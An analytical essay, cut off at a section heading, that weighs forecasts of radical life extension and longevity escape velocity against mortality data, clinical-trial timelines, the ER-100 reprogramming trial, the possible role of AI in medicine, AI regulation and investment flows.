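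The chance of living to 100 is still small. The paper estimates that 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in Hong Kong in 2019 will reach that age, compared with 3.1% and 1.3% in the United States. The German medical magazine sportärztezeitung gives the paper's ceiling as 15% of women and 5% of men. Some demographers had predicted that most of today's newborns would reach 100.

Olshansky and his colleagues also calculated how far death rates must fall to add one more year. The logic is easiest to see from the American table, where a man's yearly risk of death rises from 1.1% at 60 to 15.9% at 90, doubling about every eight years. Halving the risk at every age would therefore give each man the risk of someone eight years younger, and he would live about eight years longer. More generally, if c is the fraction by which all death rates fall and d is the doubling time,

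years gained ≈ d × log₂(1 / (1 − c))

If death rates double with every eight years of age (d = 8), adding one year to life expectancy requires cutting them by about 8%. The paper gives a similar figure, 9.5%, for Japanese men going from 82 to 83. Its figure for Japanese women going from 88 to 89 is 20.3%, which looks too high to me. By this formula, their death rates would have to double every three years to require a cut that large, while American women's double about every six years between ages 70 and 90. Rounding may explain part of the difference, since Japanese women's life expectancy in 2019 was nearer 87.5 than 88. Even a cut of about 10% per extra year would be hard to repeat decade after decade.

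Curing diseases one at a time would also add little to life expectancy, because someone who survives cancer at 80 still has an 80-year-old's risk of dying from everything else. Olshansky estimates in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* that curing cancer would add about three years and curing heart disease about 4.5, while curing all fatal diseases together would raise life expectancy to around 90.

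The paper calculates what would happen if the 0.3-year pace continued for another 75 years. Japanese women would then live to 110 on average, and 6% of them would reach 150. Olshansky told Scientific American he hoped readers would find this ridiculous. The calculation is a good argument against expecting ordinary medicine to keep up the old pace, but not against a treatment for ageing, because a treatment that worked would let people live to 150.

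### Most of the slowdown comes from the young

Period figures can mislead when death rates are changing. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) follows people by year of birth instead. In the leading countries, average lifespan rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Most people born between 1939 and 2000 are still alive, so the paper uses six methods to forecast their remaining deaths. All six predicted smaller gains, of between 0.22 and 0.29 years per birth year, and none predicted an average lifespan of 100 for any birth year.

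They also tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans they already knew. Some methods underestimated those lifespans. For one of these, the past error was 79% as large as the shortfall it now predicts, so most of that shortfall could be an error too. For the most accurate method, the past error was only 13% as large as the predicted shortfall.

In their breakdown by age, 54% of the slowdown in Switzerland comes from deaths under age 5 and 70% from deaths under 20, where there is very little left to gain. Improvements after age 60 added 0.11 years per birth year before, and they add 0.09 in the forecast. Life expectancy is therefore rising more slowly mainly because the easy gains among children have run out. Medicine is helping old people at nearly the same modest rate as before, and there is no sign here of gains in old age suddenly stopping. Andrade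 and colleagues say their results are not evidence for or against a biological limit.

Doubling the forecast rate of improvement at every age raised the Swiss gain from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still short of the old pace. Even very rapid ordinary medical progress would therefore not restore that pace for people now alive.

Research on smaller areas is more hopeful. Vesti.bg's *Продължителността на живота при хората все още не е достигнала предела си* describes a study of 450 regions in western Europe between 1992 and 2019. In the leading regions, which include Paris and parts of northern Italy, life expectancy kept rising by about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. Progress in other regions, such as eastern Germany, slowed sharply after the mid-2000s, mainly because of deaths between the ages of 55 and 74. Smoking, drinking and poverty are more likely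 causes of this slowdown than a limit on human lifespan, since people elsewhere were living longer.

### Limits that people have already passed

Demographers who predict a limit to life expectancy have often been wrong. In 1928 the American actuary Louis Dublin calculated that it could not exceed about 65 years, but women in New Zealand had already passed that age. In *Broken limits to life expectancy*, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) plotted such predictions against the highest national life expectancy in the world, which had risen by three months per year for 160 years and passed one predicted limit after another. Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy* updates the chart, which shows Norway with the highest life expectancy in the mid-1800s, non-Maori New Zealand by 1880, and other countries later.

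Record female life expectancy has since risen more slowly than the earlier trend of a quarter of a year per year. Japanese women held the record in 2000 at 84.6 years, and at that rate it would have reached about 89.4 by 2019. Life expectancy that year was 87.5 for women in Japan and about 88 for women in Hong Kong.

Olshansky's forecasts need the same check. His 1990 paper also said that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 more years, and Japanese women passed that within the decade. His ceiling of 85 has held up much better. Hong Kong is only slightly above it, at around 85.5 on United Nations estimates, and men in the leading European regions have reached 83, a year above his limit for men. He was right that gains would slow, which many of his critics denied, and I would score him ahead of them. But he calls the result "a definitive yes", which is too generous because Hong Kong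 has already passed his ceiling.

The maximum human lifespan is a separate question from the average, because the average can rise while the record stays the same. Jeanne Calment of France died in 1997 at 122, and nobody has matched her. In 2016 the geneticist Jan Vijg and two colleagues estimated that the chance of anyone living past 125 in a given year is less than one in 10,000. Vijg told Scientific American that nobody had found flaws in their data. Critics mostly attacked the analysis, objecting that the team used the same data to identify an apparent turning point in 1995 and to test for it. The objection is reasonable, and a recent review, *Natural killer cell-based senotherapy*, still treats the finding as controversial.

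Some demographers think the risk of death stops rising after about 105 and levels off near 50% a year. No age would then be an absolute limit, but a 110-year-old would have a one in 4,096 chance of reaching 122 and a one in a million chance of reaching 130. The group's death rate could also level off while each person's own risk keeps rising, if frail people die first and the survivors are unusually robust. *Decelerating Mortality Rates in Older Ages and its Prospects through Lee-Carter Approach* reports results broadly consistent with that explanation. Either way, hardly anyone will pass 122 without some change to ageing itself.

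A July 2026 model by Evgeniy Efimov, Vlad Fedotov and Leonid Malaev (Upworthy, *Science thought the human lifespan was 122 years*) examines somatic mutations, the random genetic changes that build up in the body's cells. *We've found the true limit on how long humans can live* (Hughes, 2026) explains that the model estimates how long people would live if medicine cured every other cause of ageing. In the model, people typically live between 146 and 194 years, and a few pass 550. The brain and heart limit lifespan most because they barely replace their cells. If the model is right, treatments could roughly double human life, but it would remain well short of indefinite unless someone also learns to replace those cells or repair their DNA.

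### What escape velocity would require

In the American life table, a man of 60 can expect to live another 21.79 years and a man of 61 another 21.04. Remaining life expectancy falls by 0.75 years rather than a full year because the man of 61 has survived the risk of dying at 60. To keep it from falling, medicine would have to add 0.75 years during that year, a similar amount the next year, and so on.

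| Age | Men: years left | Lost by next birthday | Women: years left | Lost by next birthday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 21.79 | 0.75 | 24.73 | 0.83 |
| 70 | 14.66 | 0.66 | 16.76 | 0.75 |
| 80 | 8.50 | 0.53 | 9.82 | 0.60 |
| 90 | 4.11 | 0.31 | 4.80 | 0.36 |

Americans' remaining life expectancy at 65 rose from 17.6 years in 2000 to 19.6 in 2019, or just over one month per year. That is much less than the roughly four months that Ray Kurzweil says research already gives people back for every year they live, according to 24tv.ua's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо*.

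Death rates show the same gap. For a man's remaining life expectancy to stay the same as he ages, next year's 61-year-olds must face the risks that 60-year-olds face now, and so on at every older age. Since the risk of death doubles about every eight years of age, death rates at each older age would have to halve about every eight years, which is a fall of 92% over 29 years. In the longest-lived populations, death rates over 65 fell by 30.2% between 1990 and 2019, according to the Olshansky paper quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough*. Death rates would have to fall nearly seven times as fast.

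Kurzweil expects health-conscious people to benefit first, and the closest large body of data on such people covers the rich. The economist Raj Chetty and colleagues found that between 2001 and 2014, life expectancy among the richest 5% of Americans rose by 2.3 years for men and 2.9 for women. That is around 0.2 years per year, better than the country as a whole but far below escape velocity. By 2014 the richest 1% were living to 87 (men) and 89 (women), according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* on the longevity news site Lifespan.io. Money and good care seem to have brought people close to, but not past, the 90 years that Olshansky expects from curing every fatal disease.

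The yearly figures are averages, and progress could come in jumps. If a treatment at 60 gave a man the body of a 40-year-old, he would reach 80 with the body of a 60-year-old. Researchers would have had 20 years to develop a better treatment, which he would need by then to stay ahead of ageing.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes to the far end of the same arithmetic. He supposes that superintelligent AI has developed rejuvenation treatments, and that everyone's risk of death stays forever at 0.07% a year, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. The average remaining life is then

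1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years

A few very long lives pull up this average, and half of people would die within about 990 years. The average also depends heavily on which group's risk of death Bostrom uses. At the 2023 annual risk for 20-year-old Americans, it would be about 810 years for men, whose risk is 0.12%, and about 2,270 years for women.

Bostrom calls the assumption conservative because superintelligence could also prevent accidents and infections. It is on those points, but it depends on treatments that work perfectly and never wear off. It also applies the death rates of a fairly peaceful period for more than a thousand years. A war or plague that killed a tenth of humanity once a century would add about 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of death and cut the average lifespan to around 570 years. The calculation shows what would follow if ageing ended, and was never meant as evidence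 that this will happen.

### Does the past tell us anything about a treatment for ageing?

The 2024 paper concludes that radical life extension is implausible this century unless people learn to slow ageing itself. Many longevity researchers objected that its title leaves out this condition. Aubrey de Grey told Lifespan.io that the paper gave solid evidence that large gains need a breakthrough against ageing, then declared such breakthroughs implausible without giving any reason. He had made a similar complaint in *Extrapolaholics anonymous* (de Grey, 2006), whose subtitle calls demographers "overconfident" for rejecting a huge rise in lifespan this century.

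The paper's mortality data come from decades in which no health system had a treatment that slowed ageing or was trying to introduce one. William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing, makes this point in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). He says past records can't show whether a new kind of treatment would break the limit. The paper itself says its limits "are not brick walls".

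Olshansky also calls ageing "inherently modifiable" and wants far more research on it. *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life extension* (Bostrom 2005) quotes a 2002 statement in which he and two colleagues already said that slowing ageing would do far more for health than eliminating heart disease, cancer and stroke. Olshansky also argues that without medicine people would live only 30 to 60 years on average, and that most people over 60 are living on "manufactured time". Rich countries passed that natural limit long ago, so a natural limit seems much less of a barrier.

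So the two sides disagree less than they appear to. According to 24tv.ua, Olshansky told *Popular Mechanics* in November 2026 that he calls longevity escape velocity "voodoo demography". The insult is fair if it means that demographic data contain no evidence of escape velocity, and Kurzweil's four months a year is a good example of what he has in mind. It doesn't refute de Grey, who bases his forecast on expected advances in biology. Steven Austad, a biologist who bet Olshansky in 2000 that someone already alive would reach 150, says the paper doesn't change his view of the bet. Both men accepted from the start that Austad could win only with a breakthrough against ageing.

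Fight Aging!, an advocacy site, replies that the industry trying to treat ageing is barely a decade old and has most of the century left. It argues that targeting the causes of ageing should work better than the old approach of treating only the symptoms. That seems likely, but the improvement could still be only five extra years of life. Medicine could change a great deal in seventy years, though several promising approaches could also fail in that time.

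Kurzweil needs evidence of a treatment strong enough to speed up progress about sevenfold by 2032, because his forecast goes against a well-measured trend. Someone who claims only that radical life extension is possible by 2100 needs much less evidence. But calling it implausible by 2100 is also a forecast, covering more than seventy years of biology, and it needs biological evidence. The Olshansky paper acknowledges that it is hard to justify any numerical estimate of what future treatments for ageing will do. I think that is correct, and a reason to be wary of confident numbers from either side.

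Mortality data do show that no drug or habit already in wide use slows ageing by much. If one did, death rates among its many older users would by now be strikingly low. Mortality data will also be part of any eventual proof of radical life extension. Olshansky says a real test must count deaths from all causes and compare treated people with similar untreated ones. To show that a treatment adds 20 years, researchers would have to observe people living those extra years.

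### What works in animals

Biologists can already slow ageing in laboratory animals. Silencing a single gene nearly doubles a worm's lifespan, as *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* recounts. Worms, flies and mice also live longer on 20 or 30% fewer calories, and they get cancer and heart disease later. Rapamycin, a drug given to transplant patients, extended the lives of the longest-lived mice by 9 to 14%, even when started late in life. Because of such results, Blagosklonny (2021) argues in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that no animal has a fixed maximum lifespan and that the human maximum has held only because nobody has treated human ageing. Turtles and naked mole-rats are further evidence that bodies can age very slowly, though whether an adult human could be given a mole-rat's biology is a separate question.

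The effects tend to be smaller in longer-lived species. Of the two big American studies of calorie restriction in rhesus monkeys, one found longer lives and the other found no clear difference. Mair's explanation for the effect is that when food is scarce, an animal does better to put off breeding, maintain its body and wait for the famine to end. If so, natural selection would have favored a large response much less strongly in humans than in mice, because a one-year famine is a third of a mouse's life but little more than a hundredth of a human's.

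De Grey, the most prominent optimist in the field, accepts a version of this argument. In *Escape Velocity* (2004), he rejects the common assumption that human lifespan would increase by the same proportion as rodent lifespan, often put at 20%. He expects more from repairing the damage of aging than from drugs that mimic calorie restriction.

If rapamycin lengthened life by 12% in people, as it does in mice, an American woman's life expectancy would rise from 81 to about 91. That is roughly the gain Olshansky estimates from curing every fatal disease. It still wouldn't be escape velocity, because even someone who ages at half speed has less life left each year. To keep remaining life expectancy from falling, treatments would have to reverse ageing or keep improving fast enough to offset it.

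The evidence for reversing aging is newer and more limited. Clearing worn-out cells has improved the health of old mice, and resetting cells to a more youthful state, called reprogramming, has extended the remaining lives of aged animals in some experiments. Researchers have only recently begun a human trial of reprogramming, for eye disease. In *Playing the Long Game Towards Radical Life Extension*, Peter Fedichev, who works in the longevity field, says that current techniques can extend life only to a limited extent and that radical life extension needs entirely new approaches. For most of the promising treatments, nobody has yet run a trial that could show whether they make people live longer.

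## How much do clinical trials and regulation slow things down?

A new drug has to get through several rounds of testing before doctors can prescribe it. Researchers first try it on cells and animals. In the United States, the company then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test it on people. Phase I trials, usually in a few dozen people, look for side effects and a safe dose. Phase II trials give the drug to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. If the results are good, the FDA reviews them, which usually takes eight to twelve months.

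The clinical stages took a median of ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) put the 2024 median at 8.9 years. Recruiting patients for a trial took 16.3 months, up from 14.9 a year earlier. At that rate, recruiting for three trials one after another would take about four years. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that the gaps between trials also grew by three months.

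Most drugs fail before approval. The table shows the share of programmes in Biomedtracker, a large trial database, that passed each stage between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Phase I | 52% |
| Phase II | 29% |
| Phase III | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 91% |
| All four | 7.9% |

Phase II is the hardest stage because it is usually the first real test of whether a drug helps anyone. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* reports slightly lower success rates for 2014 to 2023, at 28% for Phase II and 6.7% overall. Biomedtracker counts each use of a drug separately, so a drug that fails against four cancers and succeeds against one counts as one success in five. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) counted whole drugs instead and found that large companies win approval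 for an average of 14.3%, or about one in seven, of the drugs they take into Phase I.

### Fewer new drugs for the same money

Drug companies produced over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. The analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues published these figures in 2012 and called the trend Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. Research productivity halved about every nine years, much as it did in computer chip research, but drug companies' growing budgets only kept approvals level, at 20 to 30 a year.

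Scannell and his colleagues blamed four things. Every new drug has to beat the good ones already available, as if every new pop song had to be better than the Beatles and the Beatles' records were nearly free. Regulators tighten the rules after each disaster and rarely loosen them. Companies got used to adding more money and staff to research. They also came to rely on testing huge numbers of chemicals against a single molecule in the body, which finds many that act on the molecule but few that help patients.

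*Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, a later essay by Scannell, attributes the decline mostly to competition from old drugs. Cheap generics now fill more than 90% of American prescriptions, so companies look for new drugs where the old ones don't work, in diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's. Animal and cell tests also tend to be worst at predicting human results in these diseases. Scannell argues that a test that predicts well is generally more useful than the ability to test a hundred times as many chemicals. If so, regulation is only part of the problem, because abolishing the FDA wouldn't make tests in mice better at predicting which Alzheimer's drugs work in people.

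Ageing would be an unusual target for a drug company because there is no cheap generic for a new drug to outperform. But laboratory tests are a poor guide to how well a drug would work in people, because effects seen in short-lived animals tend to be smaller in longer-lived ones.

The long fall in productivity seems to have stopped around 2010. Scannell reports a modest improvement since then, with roughly twice as many approvals a year, but many of the new drugs are for rare diseases, so each helps fewer people. Companies have also been developing far more drugs, with the number rising from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025 before its first fall since the mid-1990s, according to Fierce Pharma's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*.

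The largest companies still pay more for each drug. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* puts their average cost per drug at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. American prices rose by about half over that time, so the increase in real terms was also about half. Deloitte's estimate of the return on research spending fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Without GLP-1 drugs, a new class of obesity and diabetes drugs, the 2025 return would have been 2.9%.

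### Why longer life is so slow to prove

Covid vaccine trials were quick partly because infections accumulated quickly. Pfizer needed about 170 infections for its final analysis, and with more than 40,000 volunteers in the middle of a pandemic, it recorded them in under four months. A trial of a life-extending treatment would count deaths instead, and only about 2% of Americans aged 70 die each year.

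The number of deaths a trial needs depends on how much the treatment reduces the death rate. If h is the death rate in the treated group divided by the rate in an untreated group of the same size, then

deaths needed ≈ 31 / (ln h)²

Suppose a treatment gave 70-year-olds the death rates of people eight years younger, immediately halving their risk of death. A trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, at the usual standard of statistical significance, after about 65 deaths. Suppose instead that a treatment halved the speed of ageing from 70 onwards, so that the risk of death doubled every 16 years rather than every eight. Although this would be a remarkable drug, treated people would face the same risk as untreated people on the first day of the trial, and the gap would open slowly.

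| Treatment at 70 | Years of follow-up | Cut in death rate over that time | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes people back eight years | 2 | 50% | 2,000 |
| Halves the speed of ageing | 5 | 11% | 22,000 |
| Halves the speed of ageing | 10 | 21% | 2,200 |

Trials could show fairly quickly that a powerful rejuvenation treatment works. The long wait is mainly a problem for drugs that slow ageing, such as rapamycin and others that imitate calorie restriction. But a two-year result would not show how long the benefit lasts or whether the treatment causes cancer after eight years.

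In other fields, companies avoid waits like this by using a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a blood marker that regulators accept in place of the outcome that matters. The FDA approved the first statin in 1987 because it lowered cholesterol. Seven years later, a Scandinavian trial of 4,444 heart patients showed that a statin cut deaths by 30%, which made lower cholesterol much stronger evidence that a similar drug would save lives.

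Surrogates can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats because they reasonably assumed that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. In a later trial, 63 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 in a placebo group of about the same size.

Tests of "biological age" are the obvious candidates for a surrogate endpoint in ageing trials, but no regulator accepts any of them. To validate such a test, researchers would need a treatment that both improves the score and makes people live longer, which they don't yet have. The first treatment for ageing will therefore probably have to go through a slower trial without a surrogate endpoint.

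Longevity advocates often complain that the FDA approves drugs for particular conditions and has no established route for ageing itself. TAME, a proposed trial of the diabetes drug metformin, would get around this by following about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years to see whether the drug delays several diseases of old age taken together. FDA officials were open to the idea in 2015, and the bigger problem since then has been money. Companies can also work within the existing rules by starting with a single disease, as JD Supra's *The Eyes Have It* explains. The official status of ageing therefore matters less than the missing surrogate endpoint, because even if the FDA declared ageing a disease, companies would still have to show that their drugs treated it.

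### ER-100, a first human trial of reprogramming

Life Biosciences, a Boston company, has taken the single-disease route with reprogramming, the attempt to reset cells to a younger state. Its gene therapy, ER-100, uses a modified virus to carry three genes into the nerve cells that connect the eye to the brain. These are three of the four genes that can turn an adult cell back into something like a stem cell. Leaving out the fourth should make the cell younger while keeping it a nerve cell. The genes are switched on only while the patient takes doxycycline, an antibiotic.

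Ledford (2026) recounts in *World-first* that David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard and its collaborators used the same three genes to reverse vision loss in mice in 2020. The main fear is that reprogramming could turn some cells cancerous. The eye is a sensible place to start because side effects there are less likely to kill the patient.

The FDA cleared Life Biosciences' trial in January 2026, and the company announced on 9 June that it had treated the first participant. In October, it published results from 56 days after treatment for three people with glaucoma (Life Biosciences, 2026). None had a serious side effect. In two of them, sensitivity to light improved by more than 4 decibels at 28% or more of the points on a standard map of the visual field. An independent safety board recommended moving on to a dose three times as large.

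This is weak evidence that ER-100 improves sight, because there were only three patients and no comparison group, and people often get better at visual-field tests with practice. It is somewhat better evidence that a low dose does no obvious harm in the first two months. It provides no evidence about lifespan, and the company doesn't suggest that it does.

The News International's *FDA clears first age-reversal gene therapy trial for vision loss* gives May 2027 as the expected primary completion date, when researchers will have collected the data for the trial's main question, safety. But the 18 participants will have check-ups for up to five years, so Tundra Space's *Evaluating ER-100 for Safety in People With Glaucoma* lists a final completion date of March 2032. This small safety trial, in one eye per person, is due to finish in the year for which Kurzweil forecasts longevity escape velocity.

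### A best-case calendar

Suppose, very generously, that someone had a whole-body version of this treatment ready to start Phase I in mid-2027, as soon as the main eye results arrived. Phase I takes a year. The treatment then goes straight to its final trial, which takes 16 months to enroll, and the FDA reviews the results in eight months. Skipping a separate Phase II is unusual but possible. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* describes a design for testing drugs for the nerve disease ALS that combines Phases II and III in 37 months. Running them one after the other typically takes 6.7 years.

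| Step | Takes people back eight years | Halves the speed of ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I starts | mid-2027 | mid-2027 |
| Final trial starts recruiting | mid-2028 | mid-2028 |
| Last participant joins | late 2029 | late 2029 |
| Proof of longer survival | late 2031 | late 2039 |
| Approval | mid-2032 | mid-2040 |

Even the stronger treatment would only just make it in time, and only if it worked the first time with no pauses between trials. Roughly one programme in fifteen gets from Phase I to approval. No such treatment appears to be close. Sharon Rosenzweig-Lipson, chief scientific officer of Life Biosciences, told Ledford that the company is tackling one disease at a time and isn't yet attempting whole-body rejuvenation. A single gain of eight years also wouldn't amount to escape velocity, which requires continuing gains.

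A delay of ten or fifteen years for trials and approval makes a proven, approved route to longevity escape velocity by 2032 close to impossible, even if the biology turns out to be easy. The same delay is a weak argument against radical life extension by 2060, because it is short compared with the time still available and regulators have no reason to reject a treatment that plainly works.

### Could AI shorten the wait?

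The optimists' best reply is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He predicts that powerful AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He admits that experiments and trials take time, but argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients and many years to see any effect. When a drug works very well, the effect shows up sooner, as it did with the Covid vaccines. The table of trial sizes above supports this point.

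His tenfold speed-up is also about the right size for reaching escape velocity, which requires death rates to fall nearly seven times as fast as they have been falling. Biology moving ten times faster would be enough if death rates kept pace, but they did not keep pace when DNA sequencing became thousands of times cheaper.

Amodei suggests that human lifespan could double to about 150, noting that life expectancy roughly doubled during the 20th century. That is a poor precedent because most of the earlier doubling came from preventing child deaths.

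In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei went further and speculated that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress today. The evidence so far mostly supports her. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that, among small companies, 75% of drug programmes that used AI passed Phase I, a much higher rate than for comparable programmes. In Phase II they did no better than comparable programmes, and too few have reached Phase III to judge. If every programme passed Phase I at the 75% rate and nothing else changed, about 11% would win approval instead of 8%.

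Even the Phase I advantage may be partly due to the choice of targets. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the objection that most AI projects work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. Amodei could fairly reply that companies designed these drugs years ago, with much weaker AI than they have now.

A better AI system could remove some delays. It could find stronger drug candidates, so companies waste fewer years on ones that fail. It could also search medical records for suitable patients, prepare the paperwork for the next trial while the current one is still running, and help researchers test several treatments at once against a shared placebo group. Together these changes might take several years off the usual ten.

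It would still take time for treated people to outlive untreated ones. Kurzweil proposes avoiding this delay by replacing human trials with simulated ones. But a simulation of ageing would have to predict what a treatment does to people over decades, and its predictions could only be checked against people who have had such a treatment. Tests of biological age have the same problem. Scannell adds that the data on poorly treated diseases are "lousy" by AI standards, and that better data are expensive and slow to collect.

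Even if a superintelligent system produced a perfect rejuvenation treatment at the start of 2029, on the best-case schedule it would be approved at the start of 2034. Governments could decide to trust the system and skip the trials, but then the date would depend on politics as well as medicine. Testing a second treatment might be much faster. Once one treatment had lengthened lives, researchers could identify early changes in the body that went with longer survival and use them to test the next treatment in months. The long wait may happen only once, which is another reason not to treat it as an argument against eventual success.

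### Treatment before proof

People can sometimes take a drug before it is approved, and some American rules have recently loosened. A 2018 federal law lets patients with life-threatening diseases try drugs that have passed Phase I. Montana extended this in 2023 to patients who aren't dying, and in 2025 it created licences for clinics that sell such treatments. The manufacturer still has to agree to supply the drug, and federal law restricts shipping unapproved drugs across state lines. The FDA has also adopted a policy of approving drugs based on one large trial instead of the traditional two (IntuitionLabs, *Clinical Trial Phases*, 2025). This should save a lot of money but less time, because companies often ran the two trials in parallel.

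Early access helps Kurzweil's forecast more than faster approval does. The health-conscious people he expects to benefit first could buy a treatment soon after Phase I, in mid-2028 on the best-case calendar. If it worked, their death rates would begin to fall before any trial had proved it effective. But most treatments that pass Phase I don't work, and a buyer can't tell which ones do. Someone who tried ten would probably get several that did nothing and perhaps one that did harm.

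Clinics that sell unproven treatments can also slow the trials needed to show whether those treatments work. A patient who can buy a drug has less reason to join a trial with a 50% chance of getting a placebo, and recruitment is already one of the slowest parts of testing.

### AI companies can mostly go ahead without permission

AI has no equivalent of Phase I trials. A drug needs a regulator's approval before it can be sold, but unless someone stops it, a company in the United States can train an AI model of any size and release it without approval. Some particular uses, such as reading medical scans, are exceptions.

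So far, most halts to AI training and releases have come from the companies themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said a security breach had forced his company to pause training its models. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in tests of whether it behaves as its developers intend. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the public waited about a month longer for a new model.

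On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next big model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project modelled this delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and a pause at one company doesn't bind its competitors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint about an earlier slowdown at Anthropic. He told Fortune (2026) that the field needs predictable pacing that outsiders can verify, across all the leading companies.

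Only governments could enforce that. In December 2026, the newsletter Transformer compared three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law yet. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is most like the rules for medicine, because companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model. That might not delay the predicted AI progress much, because the feedback loop that Kokotajlo and others expect takes place inside the companies, which could keep using a model for research while they waited for permission to release it.

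The draft SAFE AI Act goes further by putting government evaluators inside AI companies and allowing limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it this month, they would begin in mid-2028, after the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

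Regulation is therefore a weak objection to AI forecasts for 2027 or 2028, but a stronger one to forecasts for the 2030s, because governments would have time to pass laws and perhaps to agree on them internationally. The AI Futures Project itself wants them to, and its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with American regulation, since an international agreement may take longer. Rules that covered every leading company could delay superintelligence by years, whereas Anthropic's six weeks delayed it by two or three days.

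## What does the flow of money show?

Investment can speed up a technology, just as regulation can slow it down. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) called the pace of AI investment historically unprecedented, while research on ageing relies on small public grants and a few very rich backers. This difference doesn't necessarily show which forecast is more believable, because money is related to forecasts in several ways and only some of them make it evidence.

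Money contributes to progress when it buys computers, laboratory time or a clinical trial. It can also be evidence that a technology works, since people investing their own savings have good reason to check first. But sometimes the money is a result of the forecast. Suppose a fund manager reads an essay predicting superintelligence by 2028, finds it convincing and invests a billion dollars. The money still buys chips, but it is further evidence for the forecast only if the manager also checked something the essayist hadn't. Otherwise, citing both the essay and the investment counts the same argument twice, because an equally persuasive essay that was wrong would have attracted the same money.

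### How much each field gets

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) quoted industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years. About half would come from outside the companies, mostly as debt. Dolan's *Bond yields may finally be baking in an AI world* gives a later Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion. Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that AI companies and their suppliers already borrow more than most governments, including Britain's.

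Spending on ageing is harder to add up because "longevity" can mean anything from gene therapy to vitamin pills. The US National Institute on Aging has a budget of over $4 billion, but much of it goes to Alzheimer's disease. The institute's programme on the basic biology of ageing gets less than 1% of the country's public medical research budget. The trade publication Longevity.Technology counts private money using a wide definition of longevity.

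| | Amount | Period | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment | $7.6 trillion | Five years | Goldman Sachs, in Dolan |
| Debt issued by the largest builders of AI data centres | Over $305 billion | 2026 | Milliken and Seers |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $100 billion | July 2026 | Todd |
| Private investment in longevity companies | $8.5 billion | 2024 | Longevity.Technology |
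| US public spending on the biology of ageing | Roughly $0.35 billion | Per year, mid-2020s | National Institute on Aging |

On these figures, AI gets well over a hundred times as much money per year. A data centre can earn a good return if AI merely becomes reliable at routine office work, so most of this money isn't a bet on superintelligence. The investment is much stronger evidence that useful AI will sell than that machines will soon surpass people at everything.

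Sales to outside customers are a better signal than investment, because most customers pay for what a product already does. But these sales can be hard to identify. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which then spends it on the chip maker's chips, the accounts show $10 billion of investment and $10 billion of sales, even though no outside customer has bought anything. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such circular financing makes the underlying demand for AI hard to gauge.

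An extra billion dollars would do far more to advance ageing research than AI. It would roughly quadruple American public spending on the basic biology of ageing, while AI companies would spend it in less than a day.

### A cheap drug that nobody owns

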